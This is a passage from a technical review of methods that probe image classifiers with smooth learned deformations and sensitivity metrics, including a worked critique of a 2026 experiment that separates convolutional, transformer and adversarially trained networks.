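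The image pairs largely determine what the operators learn. Connor and colleagues choose images that are close together in the final features of a classifier trained on ImageNet, because closeness in pixel values is a poor guide to visual similarity. On photographs of faces, the resulting operators changed hair colour, skin paleness and smiling, among other things. On digits, one operator increased the curve at the bottom, which worked well for a 3, 5 or 6 but made a 1 look like an 8.

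To prevent such changes of identity, they train a second network that sets the typical range of each coefficient at each point of the latent space. Its objective penalizes transformations that move a classifier's answer away from the correct label. That alone would reduce every coefficient to zero, so a second term keeps the ranges close to a fixed distribution. A classifier trained on only ten digits per class reached 81.5% accuracy without added variation. Adding variation from operators whose coefficients had one fixed range lowered this to 70.4%, while using the learned ranges raised it to 93.6%. The same comparison included standard augmentations, but the learned ranges had an advantage over them because a classifier and labels had helped to set the ranges.

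Using this family to probe a model would be circular. The ImageNet classifier partly determines which images count as similar, so changes that it ignores may be over-represented. The learned ranges also shrink the movements that change a classifier's prediction, which are the ones a sensitivity study is meant to find. Connor and colleagues use these ranges to identify that classifier's invariances, but the ranges are poorly suited to testing other classifiers neutrally. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani avoid the problem by fitting their basis without any model.

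### Smoothness and invertibility

The four methods also differ in what their construction guarantees, as opposed to what training merely encourages.

| Method | Smoothness | Invertibility |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent covariance (Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani) | Guaranteed for every displacement field | Only for small enough steps |
| Aligned pairs (Hauberg and colleagues) | Guaranteed, in that every warp is differentiable | Guaranteed |
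| Conditional autoencoder (Wong and Kolter) | Encouraged only by the training examples | Not guaranteed |
| Transport operators (Connor and colleagues) | Guaranteed for movement in latent space | Guaranteed in latent space, not for decoded images |

The output of the last two methods need not be a deformation. For rotated and shifted digits, Wong and Kolter's generator contains modules that resample the image under a geometric transformation, but later layers can change the pixel values freely. A matrix exponential always has an inverse, exp(−Σ c_mΨ_m), but the resulting change to the image may not, because a decoder may turn two different latent vectors into the same picture. Some changes, such as a change of hair colour, also have no displacement field to invert.

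The sine-wave bank is smooth because it contains only 72 slowly varying fields, but its larger steps can fold an image. For example, a horizontal field with six half-waves across a 32-pixel image has a peak displacement of 1 pixel when its root-mean-square displacement is 0.5 pixels. The displacement then falls by at most 6π/32, or about 0.59 pixels, from one pixel to the next. Sampling positions stay in order because this drop is below one pixel. At a root-mean-square displacement of 1 pixel, the maximum drop doubles to 1.18 pixels and the image folds slightly. With five half-waves at that displacement, the maximum drop is 0.98 pixels, just inside the limit. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani apply their finished probes at both root-mean-square displacements. Those probes mix many waves, so whether one folds an image depends on the mixture.

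*Shape Derivative-Informed Neural Operators with Application to Risk-Averse Shape Optimization* (2026), which also builds deformations from a set of smooth displacement fields, recommends checking for folds by confirming that the determinant of the deformation's derivative matrix is positive in every grid cell. The determinant is the factor by which the map scales a small area, and it is negative where the map folds over. For the six-wave field, its minimum is about 0.41 at the smaller size and −0.18 at the larger. An analyst could compute the determinant for each probe and reduce the amplitude wherever it is not positive.

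A warp can pass this check and still destroy part of the image. If the velocity near a point is −5x, the flow shrinks the point's surroundings to less than 1% of their original width. The map still has an inverse, but on a pixel grid the region's contents are lost, and no reverse warp can restore them.

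## Finding the directions of greatest sensitivity within a family

A learned family fixes which deformations an analyst can apply, but a model may respond strongly to some of them and hardly at all to others. An analyst can't test them all individually, because every combination of coordinates is another deformation. For small deformations, a single matrix determines the size of the model's response to each one, and its eigenvectors give the directions of the largest and smallest responses.

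### The pullback metric

A small step of size ε in a direction v changes a representation f by about εJ(x)v, where J(x) is the Jacobian, so the squared length of the change is

‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖² ≈ ε² vᵀJ(x)ᵀJ(x)v.

The pullback metric M = JᵀJ measures a small change to the image by how far it moves the representation, so two changes of equal size in pixels can have very different lengths under M.

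M is symmetric and vᵀMv is never negative, so M has perpendicular eigenvectors with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. Any unit vector v is a sum of these eigenvectors with weights c₁, c₂ and so on, whose squares add up to 1. Then

vᵀMv = c₁²λ₁ + c₂²λ₂ + …,

which is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. It is largest when all the weight is on the top eigenvector and smallest when all of it is on the bottom one. These are the small changes that move the representation most and least. If an eigenvalue is zero, the representation does not respond to that change at all, to first order.

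### Fisher information

A change that moves a representation a long way is also easy to detect if the responses are not too noisy. Suppose an observer receives r = f(x) plus independent Gaussian noise with variance 1 in each activation. The log probability of r is −½‖r − f(x)‖² plus a constant, and its gradient with respect to the image is Jᵀ(r − f(x)). The Fisher information matrix is the average outer product of this gradient with itself. Since r − f(x) is the noise, and the average outer product of the noise with itself is the identity matrix, the Fisher information matrix for this kind of noise is JᵀJ, which is also the pullback metric.

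For a single neuron that responds to one property of a stimulus, the matrix is a single number, the squared slope of the neuron's tuning curve. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (2021) adds that the information from several neurons sums if their noise is independent.

With a general noise covariance Σ, the Fisher information is JᵀΣ⁻¹J, and the noise can reverse the ranking of directions by sensitivity. Suppose one activation rises by 3 per unit of pixel 1 and has a noise standard deviation of 3, while another rises by 1 per unit of pixel 2 and has a noise standard deviation of 0.5. Under the pullback metric, the two pixels have squared sensitivities of 9 and 1. Dividing these by the noise variances, 9 and 0.25, gives 1 and 4, so a change in pixel 2 is easier to detect than an equal change in pixel 1.

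Most artificial networks have no response noise, so assuming equal noise in every activation is a convention. Brains do have response noise, and it matters. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani took recordings from the visual cortex of mice viewing striped gratings and tried to identify the visual area each came from by matching it to recordings from other mice. Matching by sensitivity alone was correct in 22.2% of cases, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Including the measured noise covariance raised accuracy to 45.8%.

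### Eigen-distortions and human thresholds

Fisher information also limits how small a change any observer can detect. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the detection threshold is at least β/√λ, where β depends on the noise and the viewing conditions. If people come equally close to this limit in every direction, a model with eigenvalues of 100 and 1 along two eigenvectors predicts that they will need ten times as much distortion along the second to see it.

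Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, used this to test models against human vision. For each photograph and model, they computed the top and bottom eigenvectors, which they call eigen-distortions, and measured how strong each had to be for people to notice it.

The matrix M is too large to store, with about 2.5 billion entries for a greyscale image of 224 × 224 pixels. Software can still multiply it by a vector without writing it out, which is all that power iteration requires. The method starts with random noise, multiplies it by M, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each round multiplies the component along each eigenvector by its eigenvalue, so the top eigenvector soon dominates. With eigenvalues of 4 and 1, five rounds increase the top component relative to the other by a factor of 1,024. Subtracting λ₁ from every diagonal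 entry of M makes the smallest eigenvalue the furthest from zero, so the same procedure then finds the bottom eigenvector.

The experiment used six photographs. In each trial, a person saw the original and a distorted version for one second each, in random order, and chose the one that looked more distorted. The threshold for each distortion, estimated from 120 trials, was the amplitude at which the person chose correctly 75% of the time. Berardino and colleagues scored each model by the logarithm of the ratio between the thresholds for the distortions it predicted would be least and most noticeable, averaged over people and photographs. A model that shares human sensitivities should score high, because people will find the distortion it predicts is least noticeable hard to see and the one it predicts is most noticeable easy to see.

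Ten observers judged distortions from six layers of VGG16, a network trained to recognize objects. The early layers predicted human sensitivity better than the deep ones. The distortions predicted to be most noticeable were easier to see when they came from deeper layers, but those predicted to be least noticeable generally were too. The deep layers thus barely responded to some changes that people saw readily. Training to recognize objects may have made the network insensitive to these changes. The architecture also contributes in the deepest layer, which has fewer outputs than the image has pixels and so cannot respond to some small changes.

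Another 19 observers judged distortions from models that Berardino and colleagues had fitted to human ratings of image quality. One of these models was based on the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), which relays signals from the eye to the visual cortex.

| Model | Fitted parameters | Correlation with ratings of new images |
|---|---|---|
| Four-layer convolutional network | 436,908 | 0.86 |
| Weighted combination of VGG16 layers | 13 | 0.84 |
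| LGN model | 12 | 0.82 |

On the usual test with held-out ratings, the three models did about equally well, with the LGN model slightly behind. On eigen-distortions, the LGN model was clearly the best, and the convolutional network did somewhat worse than the early layers of VGG16. Simplified versions of the LGN model also beat every VGG16 layer as long as they kept local gain control, which divides a response by the brightness or contrast of its surroundings.

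The result shows that a search for extreme directions can reveal much that an ordinary sample of images does not. The score is somewhat crude, though. A model scores well if it finds one distortion that people see easily and one that they hardly see, even if the ratio of the two thresholds differs from the model's prediction. The score also leaves out every direction between the two extremes.

### Principal distortions

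Two models can have similar top and bottom eigenvectors and still differ in the directions between them. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions*, therefore search for the image changes on which models disagree most. Let d_A(u) = √(uᵀM_A u) be model A's sensitivity to a distortion u. For a pair of distortions u and v, they define the distance between models A and B as

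|log(d_A(u)/d_A(v)) − log(d_B(u)/d_B(v))|.

If A's sensitivities to u and v are 4 and 1, and B's are 1 and 2, the two logarithms are 1.39 and −0.69, so the distance is 2.08. Multiplying all of A's activations by ten doesn't change the distance, which depends only on the ratio of sensitivities within each model.

For a larger set of models, Feather and colleagues choose the u and v that maximize the variance of this log ratio across the set. These are the principal distortions of the set at that image. Two distortions are enough for any number of models. Experiments with people would take much longer with eigen-distortions, which need two per model.

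They compared several layers of the classifiers AlexNet and ResNet50 on 100 ImageNet photographs. AlexNet was more sensitive to the distortion concentrated on textured, high-contrast parts of the picture, and ResNet50 to the one concentrated on smooth regions such as plain sky. The same difference appeared in networks of each architecture trained from three random starting points, and in artificial images with texture only in the centre or only around the edge. Adding one of the distortions at finite size also tended to change the label from one architecture but not the other.

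Feather and colleagues then added networks with the same two architectures but different training. In one comparison, the added networks had been trained on Stylized ImageNet, a set of photographs overlaid with unrelated textures to make networks rely less on texture. The principal distortions still separated AlexNet from ResNet50, regardless of training. In another, the added networks had undergone adversarial training, and the distortions separated them from the standard networks of both architectures. The standard networks were more sensitive to what looks like unstructured noise, while most layers of the adversarially trained networks were more sensitive to smooth changes of colour and to shading around edges.

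Feather and colleagues infer that adversarial training changes local sensitivity dramatically and that training on stylized images does not. The first inference is well supported, but the second is weaker because the method returns whichever difference is largest in the set. The larger gap between AlexNet and ResNet50 may have hidden a moderate effect of stylized training. Comparing the two kinds of training within one architecture would be a better test. They also did not measure human thresholds for any principal distortion. They only inspected the distortions for four simple models of early vision by eye, and found the full LGN model and the simplest one closest to what people see.

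A principal distortion can also change every pixel, and it is specific to one image. A viewer can often tell from it where the models differ, but each new photograph needs a new pair of distortions.

### One matrix for a whole family

Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani remove both freedoms. They allow only deformations from the family that they fitted to photographs, and they average over images before looking for directions. Let T(x) be the matrix of deformation tangents at image x, and let P be a matrix whose K columns are the first K directions of the learned basis. A small step z in these K coordinates changes the pixels by T(x)Pz, so it changes the representation by J(x)T(x)Pz. The averaged metric is

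G = average over images of (JTP)ᵀ(JTP).

The matrix is K × K. With K = 32, the paper's main setting, it has 528 distinct entries, compared with about 4.7 million for the pullback metric of a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10. Computing it requires only the response to each of the K directions at each image, so the full Jacobian is never needed.

For a step z, zᵀGz is the average squared response over all the images. If z is random with mean zero and covariance C, averaging over z as well gives the trace of CG (the sum of its diagonal entries). Petrini and colleagues' random deformations measure this quantity, to first order, for one particular C. The two networks in the earlier example have the same average but different G matrices. The first has a 1 in the diagonal entry for the (1, 1) wave, and the second has a 4 in the entry for the (2, 2) wave.

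Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani prove that G determines the average squared response for every C, and that two models whose averages agree for every C must have the same G. The second claim follows from choosing steps along a single direction v, which gives vᵀGv. Because G is symmetric, these values for all v determine it.

### Contrast directions

The top eigenvector of G is the deformation to which a model is most sensitive on average. That may be a deformation to which every model is sensitive, so it need not reveal anything distinctive about this one. To find what distinguishes two groups of models, Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani average G within each group, using the images of one class at a time, and take the difference

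ΔG = G_A − G_B.

For a unit direction v, vᵀΔGv is the amount by which group A's average squared response exceeds group B's. The contrast directions are the eigenvectors of ΔG with the largest and smallest eigenvalues. A's average exceeds B's most along the first, and B's exceeds A's most along the second, provided that the smallest eigenvalue is negative.

Suppose a family has two coordinates, G_A has rows (4, 1) and (1, 2), and G_B has rows (1, 0) and (0, 3). Then G_A − G_B has rows (3, 1) and (1, −1). Its eigenvalues add up to 2 and multiply to −4, so they are 1 + √5 and 1 − √5, or about 3.24 and −1.24. G_A + G_B has rows (5, 1) and (1, 5), and its top eigenvector is (1, 1)/√2.

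| Direction | Group A | Group B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the difference, (0.97, 0.23) | 4.34 | 1.11 | 3.24 |
| Bottom of the difference, (−0.23, 0.97) | 1.66 | 2.89 | −1.24 |
| Top of the sum, (0.71, 0.71) | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The top direction of the sum has the largest total response, 6, but the two groups' responses differ by only 2 along it. The best contrast direction has a smaller total response, but the groups differ by 3.24. Searching only for the most sensitive direction overall would therefore miss the direction that best separates the groups.

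### Gain and shape

Two groups can differ in how strongly they respond overall or in which directions they respond to most. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani separate these differences using the trace of G. The gain, defined as the trace divided by K, is the average squared response per coordinate. The shape, defined as G divided by its trace, describes how a model's sensitivity is spread across directions, regardless of the total. In the example, the gain is 3 for group A and 2 for group B. The diagonal of the shape is (0.67, 0.33) for A and (0.25, 0.75) for B, so A responds mainly to the first coordinate and B mainly to the second.

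The full difference ΔG mixes gain with shape, so a large difference in gain can hide the difference in shape. If A's activations were all √10 times larger, G_A would be ten times larger, and the eigenvalues of ΔG would be about 42.9 and 13.1. Both are positive, so even the direction that should favour B would favour A. Yet the next layer could undo this scaling by dividing its weights by √10, leaving the model's outputs unchanged. Comparing only the shapes avoids this problem. Both shapes have a trace of 1, so their difference has a trace of 0, and unless they are identical, there is always at least one direction that favours A and another that favours B.

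Gain carries useful information, since using shape alone in the earlier layer-matching experiment reduced the best accuracy from 93.8% to 78.1%. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani build their deformation probes from the full difference, which includes both gain and shape. A probe that separates a convolutional network from a transformer may therefore reflect the overall strength of response as well as a preference for particular deformations.

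### Shared directions and image-specific directions

An analyst could instead compute the contrast separately at each image and pick the best direction for that image. On average, this always separates the groups at least as well as using one shared direction. Suppose the contrast has a diagonal of (4, 0) at one image and (0, 4) at another, with all other entries zero. The best direction for each image gives a difference of 4. The average contrast has a diagonal of (2, 2), so every shared direction gives an average difference of 2. If the diagonals are (4, −4) and (−4, 4), the image-specific directions still give 4, but the average contrast is zero, so every shared direction gives an average difference of zero.

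Using one direction for all images cannot give a higher average value than choosing the best direction for each image separately. But a shared direction lets us predict that the same movement will also separate the groups on new images, which a direction chosen for a single photograph does not.

Averaging may also give a more reliable summary when the family is large. In the layer-matching experiment, Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani either averaged the metrics over 1,024 images before comparing layers, or compared the metrics image by image and averaged the distances. With the 16 main directions of image variation, the image-by-image method was better, at 83.2% against 77.5%. With 128 directions, that method fell to 56.9%, while the averaged metric reached 81.5%. These were pixel directions, so the result may not carry over to deformations.

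The metric squares every response, so v and −v have the same value. A contrast direction therefore does not show whether a bend to the left or right would lower the score for "frog".

### Units and step size

The eigenvectors also depend on the unit chosen for each coordinate. Doubling the unit of the second coordinate in the example makes a step of 1 move the image twice as far. The difference then has rows (3, 2) and (2, −4), with eigenvalues of about 3.53 and −4.53, so the strongest contrast favours B instead of A. Converted back to the original units, the best direction for A moves from (0.97, 0.23) to (0.88, 0.47). Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani show that rotating the coordinates without stretching them has no such effect.

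Every way of measuring a deformation's size favors some directions over others. If every step has the same average displacement, directions that cross many strong edges have an advantage, because the same displacement changes more pixels. If every step changes pixel values by the same amount, movements that hardly alter the picture get a larger displacement. Anyone who reports a "most sensitive deformation" therefore needs to say which measure of size they held constant.

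The metric also describes only how the representation responds to very small steps. Suppose a representation moves by 2t after a step of size t in one direction, and by t + 3t² in another. At t = 0.1 the distances are 0.2 and 0.13, but at t = 1 they are 2 and 4. The metric ranks the first direction higher, but a visible deformation may be large enough to reverse the order. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani acknowledge that their framework does not capture strongly nonlinear behaviour of this kind.

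G also contains no information about changes outside the family, and enlarging the family does not always help. The analysis of the mouse recordings measured sensitivity to a grating's orientation, its spatial frequency (how closely packed the stripes are) and its phase (where the stripes fall). Leaving out orientation improved the identification of visual areas from 45.8% to 50.0%. Leaving out spatial frequency improved the identification of depth within the primary visual area from 46.6% to 56.9%.

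### How widely encoders spread their sensitivity

A top eigenvector deserves attention only if its eigenvalue stands clear of the others. If all the eigenvalues are nearly equal, the top direction is close to arbitrary, and a slightly different set of images may produce another one. Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, measured how evenly 26 pretrained image encoders spread their sensitivity over pixel changes. They used the singular values σ of the Jacobian, which are the square roots of the pullback metric's eigenvalues, and summarized them by the Jacobian effective rank,

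(Σσ)² / Σσ².

Ten equal singular values give a rank of 10, while values of 3 and 1 give 16/10 = 1.6. Like shape, the rank does not depend on overall strength. Chung and Kim estimated it from 32 directions per image, so their estimate cannot exceed 32, although each image has 150,528 pixel values.

The singular values of Barlow Twins, an encoder trained to produce uncorrelated features, fell slowly. Those of three other widely used encoders fell fast, which means that a few directions account for much of their sensitivity. These were CLIP, which learns from captioned pictures, DINOv2, which learns to match the output of a teacher network, and MAE, which learns to fill in hidden patches. The size of the gap depends on the images, however:

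| Encoder | Effective rank, photographs | Effective rank, noise images | Same architecture untrained, noise images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins (ResNet-50) | 28.8 | 29.4 | 31.9 |
| MAE (ViT-B/16) | 27.9 | 19.1 | 31.4 |
| DINOv2 (ViT-B/14) | 24.2 | 14.5 | 28.9 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 20.8 | 18.3 | 31.7 |

On noise images, training lowered the rank of all 26 encoders, so the concentration comes from what they learn as well as from their architecture. On photographs, MAE was nearly level with Barlow Twins, and DINOv2 ranked above CLIP rather than below it as on noise. How an encoder spreads its sensitivity therefore depends partly on the images, which is a reason to average G over the kind of images an analyst wants to understand.

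Chung and Kim also found that the rank on photographs correlated at 0.69 with accuracy in a test of recognizing the same arrangement of shapes in new colours. The three encoders with the highest ranks had the three best scores, but all three were ResNet-50s, and most of the others were transformers. The correlation may therefore be partly due to architecture, although it remained when Chung and Kim controlled for the number of parameters.

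The effective rank counts directions without identifying them, so two encoders with an effective rank of 20 may be sensitive to entirely different changes. Chung and Kim also allowed the directions to be any pixel pattern. An encoder that is sensitive to many of these patterns could still be sensitive mainly to one or two movements within a family of smooth deformations. Detecting this requires a matrix such as G, computed for that family.

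## Testing learned deformation probes on new images and models

A contrast direction describes how two groups of models differ in their responses to very small deformations, averaged over the images used to compute it. In May 2026, Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani tested whether such directions also predict the effect of larger deformations on new photographs and new networks. This appears to be the most direct test so far of learned smooth deformations as probes.

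### A check on the metric

A difference in the averaged metric G between two groups of networks would be hard to interpret if G also varied widely between networks that differ only in their random starting weights. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani tested for this variation with ten small convolutional networks trained independently on CIFAR-10. For each of the 45 pairs of networks, they compared all eight layers of one with all eight layers of the other. They counted a layer as correctly matched if the most similar layer in the other network was at the same depth, which would happen 12.5% of the time by chance.

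They measured similarity with the Spectral Riemannian Alignment Score (S-RAS), which depends on the ratios r₁ to r_K between two layers' squared sensitivities. These ratios are the eigenvalues of one metric relative to the other, after a small addition to each metric's diagonal to keep every sensitivity above zero. The score is

S-RAS = exp(−√(mean of (log r)²)).

Two layers with identical metrics score 1. If one layer's squared sensitivity is twice the other's in every direction, the score is 0.5. If there are only two directions, and the ratio of squared sensitivities is 4 in one and 1 in the other, the score is about 0.38.

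They compared S-RAS with linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), an established measure that does not account for sensitivity. CKA measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely two layers agree about which images resemble each other. CKA matched 94.4% of layers correctly. The best S-RAS result was the 93.8% reported above for 768 pixel directions, and the difference is smaller than the standard error of either figure. G is therefore reproducible enough to identify layers about as well as activations do, but only with many directions. With 32 directions, the number used in the main probe experiment, accuracy was 78.8%. Those 32 were also pixel directions, so the check supports the deformation probes only indirectly.

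### From eigenvectors to finite deformations

The main experiment compares ten ResNet-18s, which are convolutional networks, with ten small vision transformers. All 20 had ordinary training on CIFAR-10. Each stage uses different images:

| Stage | Images | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the deformation family | 500 training photographs | None |
| Find the contrast directions | 2,000 other training photographs | 5 of each architecture |
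| Test the probes | 128 test photographs | The other 5 of each architecture |

Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani repeated the last two stages with ten different divisions of the models. They took the test photographs from a pool of 256, keeping the first 128 that at least 12 of the 20 networks classified correctly, including at least four networks of each architecture. The results therefore apply to fairly easy images, with about 13 per class on average. The held-out networks also affected which images qualified, but not which probes were chosen.

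For each class, the researchers found the contrast directions within the 32-dimensional family and kept four as probes, the two that most favour each architecture. They scaled each probe's displacement field to root-mean-square displacements of 0.5 and 1 pixel, and applied it forwards and backwards at each size, producing 16 deformed versions of every photograph. All frog photographs received the same four probes, and all ship photographs received another four.

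The outcome is the change in a network's margin, the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds the highest other score. For each network and photograph, the probe score is the average fall in margin under the first two probes minus the average fall under the last two. If the first pair lowers a ResNet's margin by 1.5 on average and the second pair lowers it by 0.6, its probe score is 0.9. If the same pairs lower a transformer's margin by 0.4 and 0.6, its probe score is −0.2, and the separation between the two networks is 1.1.

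Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani describe the final step only as averaging the probe scores over held-out images and models. Presumably they subtract one group's average from the other's, as in this example, because a single average over both groups would not measure the difference between them.

### Results against three controls

The three controls use the same family of deformations, so they are equally smooth. For the random-contrast control, the researchers drew random directions and kept those with the strongest contrast between the discovery models, which they had used to find the probes. For the pooled-sensitivity control, they took directions that produce a strong response in the two groups combined, then ranked them by contrast. For the label-permutation control, they shuffled the architecture labels of the discovery models and derived probes from the resulting false groups.

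They also tested whether a held-out network's average probe score reveals its architecture. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen network from the first group scores higher than a randomly chosen one from the second, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Probes | Separation on held-out images | AUC for held-out models |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast directions | 1.10 | 0.874 |
| Random contrast | 0.43 | 0.795 |
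| Pooled sensitivity | 0.31 | 0.625 |
| Permuted labels | 0.03 | 0.474 |

The last row shows that the procedure does not separate false groups. The pooled-sensitivity result confirms on real networks that the deformations with the strongest overall effect are not the ones that best distinguish two groups.

The random-contrast control is demanding because the selection step already uses information about the models. It achieved about 40% of the separation and nearly 80% of the AUC improvement over guessing. Computing the exact eigenvectors therefore makes the effect considerably larger but helps less with identifying the architecture. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani treat the AUC as secondary evidence because ResNets and transformers are such different networks.

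The contrast probes outperformed every control in all ten divisions of the models. The one-sided p-value for each comparison is 0.00098 (1/1,024), the smallest the test can give with ten pairs. It would have been the same if the probes had outperformed the controls by much smaller margins in all ten. The p-value also overstates the strength of the evidence because the ten divisions reuse the same 20 networks and so are not independent experiments. The size and consistency of the differences are more informative.

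The result held across several settings. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani tried families of 8, 16, 32 and 64 dimensions and found that the separation was already strong at 16 and changed only modestly between 32 and 64. With one, two and four probes per side, the separation was 1.16, 1.10 and 1.08. One would expect a slight decline, because each further eigenvector has a weaker contrast than the one before. The advantage also held when they analysed the smaller and larger displacements separately.

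### The effect of averaging over both signs

Applying each deformation forwards and backwards limits what the probe score can detect. For a step of size a along a direction v, the margin is approximately

M(a) ≈ M(0) + ga + ½ha²,

where g is its slope and h its curvature along v. The fall in margin is −ga − ½ha² for the forward step and ga − ½ha² for the backward one. Their average is −½ha², so the slope cancels.

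The score is the average drop in the margin over both signs of a deformation, so it measures whether the deformation harms the classification regardless of its sign. If bending a ship's hull upwards lowers the margin by 2 and bending it downwards raises it by 2, the score is zero, although the network responds strongly and predictably to the bend. If both bends lower the margin by 1, the score is 1.

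The contrast directions, however, come from squared first-order changes in the representation, which are not mathematically guaranteed to predict the curvature of the margin. One plausible link is that moving the representation far from that of a correctly classified image, in either direction, tends to reduce the margin. The success of the probes suggests that some such link exists in these networks, so the result does more than confirm the metric numerically. But neither the score nor the metric can show which way an image must be bent to lower the margin.

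### Standard and robust training

The ResNets and transformers also had different optimizers and training lengths, so architecture alone may not explain the separation in the first experiment. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani therefore compared four groups of ResNet-18s, one with standard training and three with adversarial training against pixel changes of up to 8/255.

PGD training uses projected gradient descent to find the perturbations and minimizes the usual loss on the perturbed images. TRADES combines the loss on clean images with a penalty for differences between the outputs on clean and perturbed versions. MART gives more weight to images that the network misclassifies. Each adversarially trained group had five networks. In each of ten splits, the researchers used three networks per group to find the probes and the other two to test them.

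| Comparison | Separation on held-out images |
|---|---|
| Standard and TRADES | 1.22 |
| Standard and MART | 1.14 |
| Standard and PGD | 0.99 |
| PGD and TRADES | 0.28 |
| TRADES and MART | 0.22 |
| PGD and MART | −0.01 |

The contrast probes beat all three controls in every comparison between standard and robust networks, and in the comparison between TRADES and MART. They had no advantage between PGD and MART. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani take this as a sign that the method is selective, since it does not find a difference between every pair of groups. The result supports that interpretation, but PGD and MART may also differ in ways that these deformations do not capture.

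Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani attribute the separations to the training objective because the architecture is fixed, but this is too strong for the first three rows, since the standard and robust networks also differed in other training settings. The standard networks trained for up to 200 epochs with a gradually decreasing learning rate, and the robust ones for 110 epochs with sudden decreases. The standard recipe also included label smoothing, which trains a network to be less than fully confident in the correct label and so can directly affect its margins. The published settings list no label smoothing for the robust networks. The three robust groups share a recipe apart from the objective, so comparisons among them better isolate its effect, and their separations are much smaller.

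Differences in gain could also account for part of the larger separations. Suppose the two sets of probes lower a standard network's margin by 2 and 1, and a robust network's by 0.2 and 0.1. The networks' probe scores are then 1 and 0.1, so the separation is 0.9, even though both networks respond twice as strongly to the first set. A difference in gain is likely, since Xia and Li found that adversarial training on pixel changes also makes networks more stable to deformations. The shape-only contrast would remove such differences from the metric, but Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani report no probe results for it. Another useful check would be to divide each network's fall in margin by its average fall over all the probes.

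Several direct comparisons of the networks' internal representations already separated the groups strongly, so the probes were not needed to detect a difference. Probes could help describe that difference as changes to an image, but only if a person can interpret the deformations.

### Dependence on the chosen family

All the probe results come from one bank of sine waves. Varying the number of dimensions from 8 to 64 tests smaller and larger parts of that bank, but not finer waves, control points or deformations that follow an object's outline.

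In the mouse recordings, the choice of family determined which method appeared better. CKA identified the depth of recordings correctly in 48.3% of cases, while the sensitivity measure did so in 46.6% with spatial frequency and 56.9% without it. The 56.9% figure is the best of seven combinations tried on the same data, so it probably overstates the measure's advantage on new recordings.

### Transfer and readability

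The probes also work on new photographs and new networks, which is good evidence that the groups differ systematically. This does not show that a person can understand the difference, because pixel patterns that people cannot interpret can also work on new images and networks.

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes single patterns that change the labels a network gives to many photographs. A pattern computed for VGG-19 changed more than 53% of the labels given by each of the other architectures tested. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017) reports similar transfer on CIFAR-10, where perturbations made for VGG-19 gave ResNet-101 an error rate of 61.2%, only slightly below the rate they caused in VGG-19 itself.

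Pixel patterns also contain information about groups of models. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, generated perturbations from 135 convolutional networks and trained another network to infer properties of the source, such as the size of its filters. For one architecture on CIFAR-10, this network was about 95% accurate on perturbations from a standard gradient-based attack, compared with about 33% for guessing. Its accuracy was 44% for an attack based on random search, which depends less on the source network's internal details. Perturbations that transferred easily between networks were also harder to trace to their source. A good contrast probe has to transfer to other networks in a group but affect networks outside it differently.

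Perturbations that transfer between models are sometimes also easy for people to interpret. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, added a linear layer to networks to predict activity in human visual areas, then searched for pixel changes that would alter the predictions. Perturbations from standard networks looked like noise and barely transferred between architectures. Those from robust networks transferred better, and when they targeted an area that responds to faces, they made images look either more or less face-like.

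The readable images came from an experiment that fixed the size of the effect and let the size of the perturbation vary. Robust networks needed much larger perturbations, which are easier to see. McNeal and Ratan Murty found that random noise of equal size could not fully explain the transfer. A closer comparison would enlarge the standard networks' perturbations to the same size and test whether they transferred or became meaningful. But the robust networks' perturbations also transferred better when all perturbations were equally small, so size probably does not fully explain the transfer.

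Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani have no comparable evidence that people can interpret their deformations. They print examples and note visible differences between the probes for PGD and TRADES, but they do not name a shape or object part that the probes alter. Smoothness does not show that a probe is interpretable, because the probes from permuted labels are just as smooth and do not separate the groups. Each probe also combines up to 32 basis fields, so the resulting movement may have no short description. A direct test would show people some of the deformations and their effects, then ask them to predict which group would lose more margin under a new one.

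Even a correct prediction would leave the cause uncertain. *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (2026) describes a related local measure as capturing "sensitivity rather than causality". A finite probe does change the image, so the experiment shows that the whole deformation affects the margin. But one warp moves an object's outline, its texture and the background together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them is responsible.

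### The missing pixel control and the scale of the evidence

Every control belongs to the same family of smooth deformations, so the experiment does not show that deformations make better probes than pixel changes. One could test this by computing contrast directions in a 32-dimensional family of pixel patterns, scaling them to cause the same average pixel change as the deformations, and comparing how well the two kinds of probe separate the groups on the same held-out images and networks. If the pixel probes did equally well, the only remaining argument for deformations would be that they are easier to interpret.

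Another useful control would shuffle the pixel changes that each warp causes, as McNeal and Ratan Murty did with their adversarial patterns. Shuffling preserves the size of the change but destroys its arrangement. This control matters because Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani match their probes by displacement, and two fields with the same displacement can change the pixels by different amounts. The poor result for pooled-sensitivity probes makes it less likely that larger pixel changes alone explain the separation, but the published results do not include a direct comparison.

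The evidence also comes from small networks and photographs 32 pixels wide. A one-pixel displacement at that size corresponds to seven pixels in a photograph 224 pixels wide. In the larger photograph, deformations with at most six half-waves in each direction could not isolate a small feature such as an eye. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani call for tests on larger architectures. Their code is public, but as of October 2026 there appears to be no independent replication, published reply or peer-reviewed version of the work.

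## Deformations that show how a classifier separates two classes

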